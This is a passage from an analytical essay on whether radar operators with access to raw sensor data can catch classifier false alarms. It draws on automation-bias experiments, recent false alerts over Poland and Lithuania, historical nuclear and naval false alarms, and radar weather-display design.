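| Correlation between mistakes | Share of the software's false alarms that the operator confirms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 70% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit, because the false tracks that reach the operator are the ones the software has already misclassified as real targets.

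In one laboratory experiment, participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm, while also doing an easy or a difficult tracking task. The experiment varied whether the participants' own information was independent of the alarm's, partly independent of it or dependent on it. The more dependent it was, the worse the person and alarm together were at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which are probably closer to real life.

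Raw video comes from the same antenna as the classifier's input, so it is at best a partly independent check on an alarm. If the classifier already uses the video, a weather report or a second radar would probably be more independent.

### Radar images and airport X-rays

Two studies come closer to the radar operator's task, because the participants had to interpret real sensor images.

In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 observers looked for a missile launcher in radar images of the ground, taken from a US Air Force F-15 at a resolution of about 1.2 metres. Each observer saw 180 images twice, once without help and once with four boxes marking possible targets. A CFAR detector placed the four boxes where the echo stood out most. In two thirds of the images, one of the boxes marked the launcher.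 In the rest, all four were false alarms on the background.

On average, the boxes made observers more confident but not more accurate or faster. Performance varied greatly with how many of the boxes were correct. Observers did best when most of the boxes marked vehicles, and did worse than with no help when every box was false. Trees and bushes also reduced accuracy, speed and confidence.

The observers could see the whole radar image in every trial, so access to less processed data did not protect them from false cues. However, every image contained a launcher and the observers only had to say where it was, so the study did not measure whether people can reject an alarm when there is no target. None of the 12 observers had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in similar experiments.

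See and colleagues also review a 1986 study by Jauer and others that shows that a few false cues per image can cancel the benefit of cueing. Without cues, operators found the target 67 per cent of the time. With cues, they found it 93 per cent of the time when the system made no false alarms, 90 per cent when it made one per image, and 67 per cent when it made three.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 112 professional airport security screeners for *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* and analysed the results of 99. The screeners searched 534 realistic X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives, with 15 seconds per image. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around suspicious areas. It marked 75 per cent of the bombs and made 32 mistakes.

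For one group of screeners, the detector made all 32 of its mistakes on harmless bags. For a second group, all 32 were miscues, in which the detector's red frame marked something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. A third group had some of each. Screeners missed more knives when the detector gave miscues, perhaps because the frame drew their attention away from the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues had expected this, particularly for knives, which are harder to find than guns.

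A radar classifier could have the same effect if it marked the edge of a storm as a drone while a real drone appeared elsewhere on the screen. An operator who checked the symbol against the raw video could correctly identify the rain and still miss the drone. Huegli and colleagues suggest giving screeners clear instructions, or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a separate inspection. Screeners would then not have to judge the detector's alarms while searching for other weapons.

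### Long watches

People may also notice less the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Cymek and colleagues cite a 1948 experiment by Mackworth on prolonged visual search as evidence of it. Because of this decline, European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening.

In the second-person experiment, people working alone checked slightly more as the 48 minutes passed, while people in pairs checked slightly less. But something new appeared about every 20 seconds, and the participants also had two other tasks. An air-defence watch can last for hours without a threat, so the experiment is weak evidence about attention during a quiet night.

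The decline affects operators more when they use raw video to find targets the software has missed than when they use it to check an alarm. An alarm gives them a reason to look and a place to look. Without one, they must search continually for something that is almost never there, which people find hard to sustain.

### From the laboratory to air defence

Several features of the experiments probably change the size of these effects, in different directions. Acting on an alarm took one click, whereas real responses usually involve much more work, so Manzey and his co-authors warn that the chemical-plant experiments may overstate how readily people act. The students also lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. Where missing a threat is much worse than responding to a false alarm, people might ignore fewer alarms than the students did.

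The greatest difference between the experiments and radar work is that the heat picture always showed whether an alarm was true, while a radar operator may look at the video and remain unsure. The experiments don't show how good the data must be for people to keep checking a system that is usually wrong. The share of true alarms also stayed fixed and participants knew what it was, whereas on a real radar it can change within minutes as a storm arrives.

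Trained operators may do better than students because they know what rain and birds look like on their own radar. They may also have routines for confirming an alarm and colleagues who have other information. But the airport study found that professionals can be misled too, and simulator training did not prevent automation bias in the life-support experiments.

Neither these studies nor the TIESPAD display trial measured how often operators with raw radar video correct a classifier. A direct test could replay the same recorded alarms to two groups of trained operators, one seeing only symbols and the other also seeing the video. It would need to count both the false alarms each group rejected and the real threats each group wrongly dismissed. Even if the operators with video dismissed none of 59 independent threats, the test would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they dismiss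 fewer than about one in twenty threats.

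## What happened in real false alarms?

Participants in the experiments could check an alarm in seconds and at no risk. In real operations, a crew may need to send fighters or a search party to check one. The sensor data exposed the mistake in some well-known incidents, but in others it misled people to begin with.

### Four alerts in Poland and Lithuania

Since 2024, several radar alerts near NATO's eastern border have ended without anyone finding an aircraft, drone or missile. The first evidence in all four alerts below came from air-surveillance radar.

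| Date | What the radar seemed to show | How people checked | Time to an official answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | An object entering Poland from Ukraine | Ground and air search, review of radar and satellite data | 10 days | Weather, interference or a system failure |
| 13 September 2025 | Drones entering Poland from Ukraine | Fighters | About 2 hours | Possibly weather |
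| 6 September 2026 | An object entering Poland from Belarus | Helicopter, review of radar recordings | About an hour | A large flock of birds |
| 13 September 2026 | A drone near Vilnius, Lithuania | Fighters | 38 minutes | A flock of birds |

It is unclear from the public accounts whether software or a person first mistook these echoes for a threat, so there is no good reason to call the false alarms classifier errors.

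The 2024 alert came during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. General Maciej Klisz, Poland's operational commander, said that at least three radar stations had confirmed the object's entry at 6:43 a.m., and that it disappeared after flying about 25 kilometres over Poland, according to the Polish news agency PAP. He was sure from its course, speed and height that it was not a missile, and thought it was most likely a drone. Deccan Herald's *Poland backs off claim drone violated airspace during Russian attack on Ukraine* (2024) explains that the weather kept the military from identifying the object with certainty, so firing at it might have hit a light aircraft.

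Agreement between three stations makes receiver noise or a fault in one radar an unlikely cause. It is much weaker evidence of what the object was, because a rain shower or a flock of birds can return an echo to all three.

The reported times also cast doubt on whether the object was a drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian Shahed drone spent over half an hour in Polish skies* (2024), citing the Polish broadcaster RMF FM, reported that the contact spent at least 33 minutes over Poland. An object that covers 25 kilometres in 33 minutes averages about 45 kilometres an hour. That is an ordinary wind speed and about a quarter of the normal cruising speed of a Shahed, the Russian attack drone that military sources suspected. But the object may have followed a winding path, and the distance and time come from different reports.

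Searchers found no wreckage. Polskie Radio's *Polish general says no airspace violation occurred on Aug 26* reports that they covered more than 3,200 square kilometres from the air and 250 on the ground, and that analysts examined satellite images of another 310. On 5 September Klisz announced that the object had probably never entered Poland. He said that the analysis had changed his assessment of the data, but not the data itself. Defence24's *Operational Commander* adds that he was 99 per cent certain.

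The failed search alone could hardly justify that figure. A Russian missile that came down in a forest near Bydgoszcz in December 2022 lay undiscovered for months. Suppose Klisz was at first 90 per cent sure that the object was a drone. An empty search would reduce that to 1 per cent only if the searchers would miss a crashed drone just once in about 900 searches. The rest of his confidence must have come from other evidence, such as the radar data, satellite images and allied documents that his staff reviewed.

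Outsiders cannot judge how much the radar data contributed to the verdict. The Polish Ministry of National Defence told parliament that the command had re-analysed the radar signals from that day, but the record of the analysis is classified. *Poland finds no evidence of airspace violation by Russian drone* (Krychkovska, 2024) reports that a special commission reached the same verdict in October. The commission kept its other conclusions secret so that outsiders could not learn what might be wrong with the monitoring system. The two theories in the Polish press were a weather phenomenon and electronic interference or a system failure.

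The alert of 13 September 2025 came three days after Russian drones crossed into Poland and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Lublin airport closed while fighters investigated. According to The Washington Times (2025), the military later said that these checks had not confirmed what its systems indicated, and that weather could have produced the recordings. The quoted statement doesn't specify the type of weather and presents it only as a possible cause. Fighters can also fail to find an object that is there, as the F-15s' unsuccessful search over Montana in 2023 suggests.

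On 6 September 2026, the Polish command sent a Mi-24 helicopter towards a contact east of Lublin while analysts went through the radar recordings, according to Spider's Web's *Wojsko zamknęło kawałek polskiego nieba. Alarm wywołało stado ptaków*. Antena 3's *Polonia a fost alertată de o ţintă aeriană suspectă venind dinspre Belarus* reports that the authorities stopped civil flights at some altitudes and Rzeszów airport suspended operations. The command first said it wanted to rule out weather. In a later statement, quoted in European Pravda's *Польша заподозрила нарушение воздушного пространства со стороны Беларуси, это оказались птицы* (2026), it said airspace surveillance equipment had recorded a large flock of birds passing. The statement does not mention what the helicopter crew saw, so the crew may have identified the birds by sight. If analysts identified them from the recordings,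 this is the best of the four examples of radar data exposing a false alarm.

A week later, visual identification settled an alert in Lithuania. The authorities closed Vilnius airport and told residents to take shelter. A NATO jet from Šiauliai, in the north of the country, found that the reported drone was a flock of birds, according to Sytas (2026), in *Lithuania says drone sighting turns out to be flock of birds*. The alert lasted from 12:59 to 1:37 p.m., according to Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026).

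Thirty-eight minutes is a quick answer to an alert that needs an aircraft, but it is too slow to stop a real attack. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover the roughly 30 kilometres from Belarus to Vilnius in ten minutes.

General Drewniak, the former Polish air force inspector, told Interia that nobody can be completely certain what an object is from radar alone, so crews use optical equipment or send a pilot. He said that if they relied only on radar, they might fire a missile at a hundred storks. He also warned that Russia could deliberately cause such alerts by flying balloons or drones fitted with a reflector that makes the echo five times stronger. In that case, raw data would show an operator a real, solid object and could make a harmless decoy more convincing.

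### The missile of 30 July 2026

Five weeks before the first of the two bird alerts, an unidentified contact over eastern Poland turned out to be a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile. Russia attacked Ukraine that night with 74 missiles and 284 drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Poland confirms Russian Kh-101 missile fell in Lublin region*. Poland already had two F-16s, two MiG-29s and a radar aircraft in the air, and was tracking about 20 targets that might approach its border.

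At 3:29 a.m. one of them came within about five kilometres of the border and turned back. At 3:40 radar showed another inside Poland, and an F-16 went to intercept it, but the contact vanished at 3:46. The missile had exploded in a field near Tarnawa-Kolonia and left a crater ten metres wide, according to Shelton (2026), in *Poland says Russian ballistic missile violated airspace*. Nobody was hurt.

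General Ireneusz Nowak, by then the operational commander, said he had the authority to order a shot. But Polish law required pilots to intercept and identify a target first unless it was attacking Poland, and the missile hit the ground before the F-16 pilot could identify it. Ukrainian MiG-29s, which do not carry NATO's identification equipment, were chasing missiles near the border, so radar could not rule out that the contact was one of them. Інше ТВ's *Польські військові досі пояснюють, чому не збили російську ракету* (2026) gives this account and cites a Polish analysis suggesting that the radars detected the missile late.

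According to this analysis, the missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Poland, but only about five and a half minutes passed between its detection there and the explosion. To cover 100 kilometres in that time, it would have had to fly at nearly 1,100 kilometres an hour, much faster than a Kh-101 cruises. If it had already flown 30 kilometres over Poland when radar detected it, the required speed falls to about 760 kilometres an hour. Other reports put the crater 80 or 90 kilometres from the border, which would reduce the distance the missile flew undetected unless it took an indirect route.

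Civilians had even less warning. Sirens sounded at 3:50, four minutes after the missile had disappeared from radar, and did not sound everywhere they should have, according to Kozubal (2026), in *Rosyjska rakieta nad Polską. System alarmowania i ostrzegania nie zadziałał najlepiej*.

The crews ran out of time even though nobody dismissed this alert. Waiting another minute to see whether the contact drifted with the wind, as the wartime Navy manual advised, would have used almost a fifth of the time available. On the public evidence, the track also resembled the one from 2024. In both cases, an unidentified contact crossed from Ukraine during a large attack and then vanished inside Poland. A rule that dismissed the 2024 contact on those grounds would also have dismissed this missile.

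Missed detections may be more common than false alarms. In answer to another parliamentary question, the Polish Ministry of National Defence said that its radars had not detected the objects responsible for the great majority of airspace violations in the period concerned. Raising thresholds to avoid bird alerts would cause more misses.

### What Stanislav Petrov could see in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a report that the United States had launched a missile. The report came from an infrared satellite, which detects the heat of rocket exhaust, not from a radar. Reports of four more launches followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to decide whether the attack was real.

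*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground. But high clouds are above much of that air. Near the equinox, the Sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors, sending the sensor far more light than clouds normally scatter. As different clouds began to reflect, the system reported one launch after another. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, though the Soviet Union's later decision to watch the same fields from a second, very different angle supports it.

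Petrov had several things to inspect, which Chatham House describes in a study of near nuclear use:

| Evidence | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Readings from other satellites | Agreed with the warning |
| The computer's reliability rating | The highest possible, which made Petrov suspicious |
| Visual check | Bad weather prevented it |
| Ground radar and telescopes | No confirmation |

The reliability rating bothered him because he thought it was higher than the system could technically achieve under those conditions. He had spent several weeks removing faults from its main computer, and the satellites had a poor record.

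Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the operators who looked at the satellite's observations directly had reported no missiles, but they were only a supporting service, and under procedure he had to rely on the computer. Their report is evidence of a false alarm, but only to the extent that they could have seen a real launch. If the weather or the lighting hid the missile fields, they would have seen no missiles even if there had been a launch.

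The missing radar confirmation was also weak evidence at first, because ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes after a satellite could report a launch. An empty radar screen was strong evidence against an attack only after that delay. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons for doubt, but he had to give his assessment before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

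His best-known reason was strategic. He expected an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles from several bases, but the system reported five from one. This reasoning relied on the computer's count of launches and knowledge of how a war would probably begin, so it would have worked equally well if he had seen only symbols on a screen. It could have misled him if the satellite had detected only part of a larger attack.

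Petrov reported the alarm as false while privately putting the odds of an attack at about 50/50. His decision shows that a person can use context that designers did not give the software, but it is poor evidence for the value of raw data. The sensor really had received bright infrared light, and the other satellites' readings apparently agreed. A closer look at the same measurements might have made him more confident that the attack was real.

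### The Moon, a test and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960, the new US early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported what looked like a large missile attack. It had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return. A radar that transmits 27 pulses a second sends about 70 more pulses in that time. The software may measure the echo's delay from one of those later pulses and calculate a range of only a few thousand kilometres.

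The operators could have found the mistake from the receiver data by stopping transmission. Echoes from missiles within 5,500 kilometres would have ended in less than a twentieth of a second, whereas those from the Moon would have continued for more than two and a half seconds. The well-known accounts give more weight to a political clue. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, where he was unlikely to be during a Soviet attack. The accounts don't make clear how long the alarm lasted or how far the radar evidence had already undermined it. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

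Sensor data played a much clearer part on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD and several other US command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite stations and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and resolved the alarm in about six minutes. By then the Air Force had sent up fighters. The screens had shown a realistic attack because data from a software test had entered the live warning system.

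On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing erratically, command centres had different figures, and NORAD's own sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later. Investigators traced it to a cheap chip in the communications equipment, which had inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

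In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, the error entered the system after the sensors, so people could check the alarm against sensor data that the error had not affected. At Thule and in the Soviet case, as in a false alarm from rain, the sensor detected something real and the system misinterpreted it. The sensor data contained the same misleading signal, so people needed to test it in a new way or find another source of evidence.

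### When the display misled its operators

Crews have also been fooled by unprocessed echoes, with no classifier involved. One night in late July 1943, US battleships and cruisers were blockading the Japanese-held island of Kiska, in the Aleutians, when radar operators on several ships reported a group of contacts about 15 miles away. The ships fired roughly a thousand heavy shells at the contacts over about half an hour, aiming by radar.

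Nobody fired back, and the Americans found no ships or wreckage. Sailors named the action the Battle of the Pips. The contacts had not appeared on every ship's radar, which could have been a warning that they depended on the settings or design of particular radars.

One explanation is that the radars picked up mountains on islands more than 100 miles away and showed them much too close, as the Thule radar did with the Moon. The false contacts would have appeared to move as the ships moved. Another explanation is large flocks of shearwaters, seabirds that gather in those waters. Neither explanation has been proven. Because of the mistake, the ships withdrew to refuel and rearm, which allowed the Japanese to evacuate more than 5,000 men from Kiska unnoticed on 28 July. Allied troops invaded the empty island in August.

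On two successive weekends in July 1952, air traffic controllers in Washington saw unexplained radar contacts. The controllers were experienced, their screens showed the raw echoes, and radars at more than one site showed something unusual. The Air Force sent fighters. Most of the pilots found nothing, though some people in the air and on the ground reported lights.

On 29 July, three days after the second series began, Major General John Samford told reporters that the likely cause was a temperature inversion, a layer of warm air above cooler air that bends radar beams towards the ground. The senior controller, Harry Barnes, disagreed. He knew the effects of inversions and thought these contacts looked like solid objects.

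The Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran US air traffic control, studied similar contacts and published its findings in 1953. Many moved in the same direction as the wind but about twice as fast. A small moving patch in the inversion could explain this. If the patch reflects part of the beam down to the ground, the beam lands about as far beyond the patch as the patch is from the radar, so the ground echo appears about twice as far away as the patch. The false contact therefore moves about two kilometres for every kilometre the wind carries the patch. A controller who compared the contact's speed with the wind, as the wartime manual recommended, would have seen a clear mismatch and had reason to suspect an aircraft.

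The study gives a plausible mechanism for many of the Washington contacts, though it cannot explain each one individually. Barnes's confidence came from real experience, but mostly with echoes that resembled those he could already explain.

The most serious case was in the Gulf of Tonkin. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported radar contacts that seemed to be a second attack. Sonar operators reported more than 20 torpedoes. The ships manoeuvred and fired for several hours, but the two ships' radars often did not show the same targets, and Navy pilots overhead saw no boats.

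Within hours, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, warned his superiors that many of the contacts were doubtful. He suggested that unusual weather effects on radar and overeager sonar operators might be responsible, and he recommended a full review before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes the same day. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him wide authority to use force in Vietnam.

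Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, concluded from intercepted communications that no attack took place on 4 August 1964. The government released his study in 2005. The crews fought targets that were not there, even though they had the radar echoes, sonar and a second ship. The sonar was a poor independent check because the *Maddox*'s own sharp turns probably produced many of the torpedo noises. Herrick saw the problem fairly quickly, but his doubts did not stop the response.

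The real attack on 2 August had led the crews to expect another. Expectation also influenced the Soviet air defence forces in September 1983, weeks before Petrov's alarm. Chatham House recounts that they were tracking a US reconnaissance aircraft near Kamchatka when it crossed paths with an off-course Korean airliner. They lost the reconnaissance aircraft and followed the airliner as though it were the same plane. The radar contact was real in this case, but they misidentified it. A fighter pilot then followed the airliner and reported its flashing lights, but no one on the ground treated his report as a reason to reconsider the identification. He shot the airliner down on orders, killing all 269 people aboard.

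### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

The share of false alarms that people caught is a very poor measure of how well they judge warnings, because the list includes only warnings that were false. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right about every case on the list, but would also have dismissed the missile of 30 July 2026. A success rate has to include real threats, which most collections of false alarms leave out.

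Publicity distorts the count as well. Let s be the true share of false alarms that operators catch, c the chance that a caught one becomes famous and m the chance that a missed one does. The share of catches among the famous cases is then

sc / [sc + (1 − s)m]

which equals s only if c and m are the same. The next table assumes that operators really catch 60 per cent.

| Chance that a catch becomes famous | Chance that a miss becomes famous | Apparent success rate |
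|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 1% | 88% |
| 1% | 5% | 23% |

The well-known cases could mislead in either direction. People remember Petrov because he may have prevented a nuclear war, and the Gulf of Tonkin because the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War afterwards. An operator who looks at the radar video, recognises a rain shower and deletes the symbol will probably leave no public record.

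Official figures suggest that the famous NORAD alarms were a small share of the alarms in that period. In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that over 18 months the US warning system had produced 147 indications that needed evaluation as a possible attack, and about 3,700 lesser ones. Histories usually describe only two or three, which involved test data and a faulty chip. These are not a fair sample of the ordinary alarms, many of which came from sensors.

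Even a complete list of outcomes would not isolate the effect of raw data. Petrov had satellite readings, a suspicious reliability score, experience with the computer and a theory about American strategy, and nobody can know what he would have decided if one of these had been missing. He was also on duty only because a colleague was ill. The Polish command likewise had recordings, a helicopter and the knowledge that no large Russian attack was under way.

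## How can raw data be kept usable when there is too much to inspect?

Polish analysts took ten days to reach a conclusion about one radar contact in 2024. An operator on watch may get a new alarm every minute or two and cannot study each one that carefully. Designers must therefore choose which raw data to keep, how to show it and which alarms a person should examine.

Engineers automated detection largely because operators' attention was limited. Trunk writes in *Automatic Detection, Tracking, and Sensor Integration* that operators can detect and track targets very accurately but soon become overloaded and tired, and can follow only a few targets by hand. Even that may overstate their capacity, since US Navy search radars had needed extensive attention from operators to give a useful picture even in clear conditions, according to Emch and Kirkland in *Search Radar Automation*.

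### A time budget for checking alarms

Suppose a radar raises 40 alarms an hour and an operator takes 90 seconds to check the raw data behind each one. The checks fill the operator's whole hour. The next table shows the percentage of one operator's time needed for other alarm rates and checking times. Anything above 100 per cent needs more than one operator.

| Alarms per hour | 15 seconds per check | 45 seconds | 90 seconds | 180 seconds |
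|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 8% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 17% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| 120 | 50% | 150% | 300% | 600% |

These are averages, and alarms do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every check takes s seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins as

ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checking takes. With 90-second checks, the average wait is 45 seconds at 20 alarms an hour, 135 seconds at 30 and almost seven minutes at 36. At 40 the queue keeps growing, even though the budget appears to balance. Storms make this worse because their alarms come in clusters. If a line of showers set off 20 alarms together, the last would wait more than 28 minutes.

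Nobody could check every false detection a radar produces before its tracking filter. For a radar that updates every 4.8 seconds, Stone (1989), in *Advances in Primary-Radar Technology*, lists 20 false alarms per scan before the filter and one per scan after it. Even one per scan is 750 an hour, which would take more than an hour to check at five seconds each.

### How air traffic radars lost the weather

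Engineers designed airport radars to suppress echoes from rain because controllers need to keep aircraft apart. But controllers also need to know where storms are, and the suppression degraded the radar's picture of them.

Puzzo, Troxel and colleagues (1989) explain in *ASR-9 Weather Channel Test Report* why older airport radars showed rain unreliably. In heavy rain, these radars switched to circular polarisation, in which the wave's electric field rotates as it travels. A round raindrop reverses the rotation, and the receiver rejected reversed waves. This weakened the rain's echo by up to 18 decibels, a factor of about 60, with little effect on echoes from aircraft. The filter for stationary echoes also removed rain that was barely moving toward or away from the radar, especially close to the airport, where ground clutter was strong and aircraft were most crowded. The brightness of the remaining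 rain depended on the radar's settings as well as the weather, so a faint patch could be drizzle or a suppressed thunderstorm.

Lincoln Laboratory first hoped to recover the weather from its Moving Target Detector by using software to subtract the ground echo stored in the detector's clutter map from the latest total, leaving the rain. Karp (1982), in *En Route Weather Data Extraction from ATC Radar Systems*, explains why the laboratory gave up on this method after working with four radars in 1979. Some ground echoes varied by 6 decibels either way, a factor of four. If the map held 100 units for a hillside, the real echo might be anything from 25 to 400, so the subtraction could show 300 units of rain in a clear sky or hide a real shower. Echoes from woodland also drifted by up to 6 decibels from day to day, apparently as the trees got wet and dried out. About a tenth of the map's 500,000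 cells had these problems, which Karp considered too many.

The detector's Doppler filters were unsuitable too, because they would have removed slow rain and distorted the outlines of storms.

Karp proposed a separate weather channel with its own receiver and processor. It would take some of the antenna's signal, weakening the aircraft channel by about 1 decibel, or a fifth of its power. He thought tilting the antenna down would more than make up for the loss. In each cell, the processor would use the weakest filter that could suppress the clutter, to preserve as much of the rain signal as possible.

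His team tried this on ground clutter recorded at Bedford, Virginia. Most cells needed no filter for intense rain, but many needed the strongest one, which cut clutter by 40 decibels, for weak rain. The laboratory had demonstrated the main parts individually but had not built the full system or tested it with controllers. Karp wanted the test with controllers to examine whether showing more levels of rain intensity would make the measurements seem more accurate than they were.

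### The weather channel in use

The ASR-9, an airport radar that the FAA planned to install at more than 100 sites, has a separate weather channel that sorts rain into six levels, updates its rain map every 30 seconds and lets the controller display any two levels.

In 1988 Puzzo and colleagues compared it with other radars in Huntsville, Alabama, using data from 19 weather events. It came within one level of a similar radar at least 78 per cent of the time, and at least 96 per cent after they corrected an apparent 3-decibel calibration difference. They did not examine how controllers used the measurements.

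The channel smooths its map heavily to keep it from flickering. For each 1.9-kilometre stretch of range, it first reports the highest level that at least half the cells exceed. It then takes the median of three scans and smooths across neighbouring cells. Finally, it gives each cell the highest level in the three-by-three block around it.

That suits a controller who wants to steer aircraft well clear of storms, but it works poorly for checking a doubtful alarm. The first step can remove a core of heavy rain less than about 900 metres deep from the map, and compact cores are the most likely to start false tracks. The last step spreads heavy rain outwards by about 900 metres, so a drone flying just outside a shower could appear to be inside it. These effects follow from the processing steps, but the Huntsville tests did not measure them.

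The smoothing also removed a visual cue that people could have used to tell real weather from false. During anomalous propagation, distant ground echoes appeared on the map as rain. Cullen (1996), in *Anomalous Propagation Ground Clutter Suppression with the Airport Surveillance Radar*, reports that these echoes were easy to tell from real rain in less processed data, where the echoes looked ragged and mottled and the rain changed smoothly from one strength to the next. On the controllers' displays they looked much the same, and controllers filed numerous formal complaints.

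Turning off the weather display whenever false weather appears can hide real storms too. Puzzo and colleagues suggested doing so, reasoning that the conditions that bend radar beams do not produce thunderstorms. That may be reasonable on a calm night, but in Cullen's data from Orlando, Florida, the main cause of false weather was cool air flowing out of thunderstorms that had already formed. Real and false storms were therefore on the screen together.

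Lincoln Laboratory used software to remove ground echoes based on the Doppler data. Ground echoes have a narrow spread of speeds, so the software flagged every cell with a spread below 0.7 metres a second, along with its neighbours in range. It then cleared the flag from any cell moving faster than 1 metre a second and deleted the cells that were still flagged. Cullen tested the software on nine episodes from 1991 and 1992.

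| Strength of echo | False weather removed | Real weather removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (heavy) and above | 96.1% | 0.5% |
| Level 2 (moderate) and above | 93.5% | 1.4% |

On the worst day, the software deleted 8.8 per cent of the real weather at level 2 and above. Most such mistakes were at the edges of rain.

A person produced the correct answers by outlining the false weather by hand on the less processed picture, with help from velocity data and a second radar, so the study has no measure of how often that person was wrong. It also has little night-time data, because the engineers did not routinely record late in the evening or early in the morning. But the results are good enough to suggest having software search the raw data first and a person examine what it cannot settle.

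### Comparing ways to show weather

Preferences are a weak guide to which weather display works best. *The Evaluation of Several Display Parameters for the Flight Service Automation System* (Paul and Stemple, 1982) had ten specialists from US flight service stations, which give pilots weather information, rate several displays in June 1979. They liked filled contours best, then raw radar, then unfilled contours. On the colour screens, filled contours averaged 5.5 to 6.0 out of 6, and unfilled ones 3.7 to 4.7. The "raw" picture was itself digitised and showed echo strength in different colours or shades.

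Paul and Stemple collected opinions rather than measuring performance, and they caution that even experienced controllers may think they do better with colour when they do not. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, with colour last. Filled contours have a drawback for judging alarms because a uniform fill hides texture, which was the clue to false weather in Orlando.

*Target Tracking at the National Weather Radar Testbed*, by Yeary, McGuire and colleagues, describes a later radar in Norman, Oklahoma, that fed the same raw data to a weather processor and a separate aircraft tracker. An operator could overlay the results. In a September 2005 test, the system's tracks matched those from a nearby airport radar, but a lot of clutter also appeared because the prototype had no clutter filter.

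Unlike Karp's design, copying digital data takes no power from the aircraft channel, but the two tasks still compete for the radar's time. In one experiment, the radar took about 20 seconds to return to the same patch of sky. Yeary and colleagues considered that too slow to follow a turning airliner, which can turn through 90 degrees in 30 seconds.

### Opening the echoes behind an alarm

The most direct way to make raw data usable is to let the operator click on an alarm and replay the echoes that caused it. The chemical-plant experiments suggest that people will use such a feature if they have time, and the TIESPAD trial suggests that replaying several scans makes movement easier to follow. Storage is a small obstacle, since a minute of full-circle video takes 600 megabytes at the Point Mugu rate of 10 million bytes a second.

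The main limit is the operator's time. As a matter of engineering judgement, the replay should open zoomed in, with the wind marked, and should show the echoes before the classifier's label so that the label influences the operator less. It could also group alarms that lie on the same band of rain. One 90-second look might then settle 20 alarms that would otherwise take half an hour, though the operator could dismiss a real drone in the group along with the showers. A replay linked to alarms also doesn't help the operator find targets that never triggered one.

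A display that always shows weather behind the symbols lets an operator see at once, without clicking, that an alarm lies on the edge of a storm. But it makes the screen busier, and the weather shown may be false or slightly out of place, as happened with the ASR-9. Operators might also learn to ignore every alarm in rain, which would give an attacker a good reason to fly there. The overlay is better used as a prompt to open the replay than as grounds for dismissing an alarm, though this too is a judgement that would need testing.

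### Sorting alarms by confidence and unfamiliarity

Confidence grades could help operators decide which alarms to open. If 30 of the 40 alarms in the time budget were clear enough to need no check, the other ten would take 15 minutes. This saves time safely only if the grades are right, and they can be far off, as in the earlier example of a 99 per cent score that was worth only 21 per cent in a storm. Karp's concern about rain levels also applies, since a score of 87 per cent looks more exact than a label such as "doubtful". A sensible design might use three or four broad grades and recalculate them as the amount of clutter changes. Operators would still not check the alarms that the software graded wrongly with high confidence.

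Software could also refer unfamiliar echoes to a person without labelling them, using the kind of anomaly score described earlier. This works only while unfamiliar echoes are rare. If a radar produced 2,000 tracks an hour and the software referred 1 per cent, an operator would spend half an hour checking them. If an unusual storm raised the share to 20 per cent, each hour's tracks would take ten hours to check. Designers would need to limit referrals and decide in advance whether to treat any surplus as threats or as clutter, and either choice could be harmful. The software would also fail to refer unfamiliar echoes that resembled a known class.

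### Checking with another sensor

A second sensor can help resolve cases that are unclear from the first alone, and air traffic engineers have used this approach to identify false weather. *Optimizing the ITWS Algorithm Designed to Remove Anomalous Propagation Ground Clutter*, by Boorman, Isaminger and Mann, describes software that compares the ASR-9's weather data with maps from other weather radars. If the ASR-9 shows a storm where the others show nothing, the storm is probably false.

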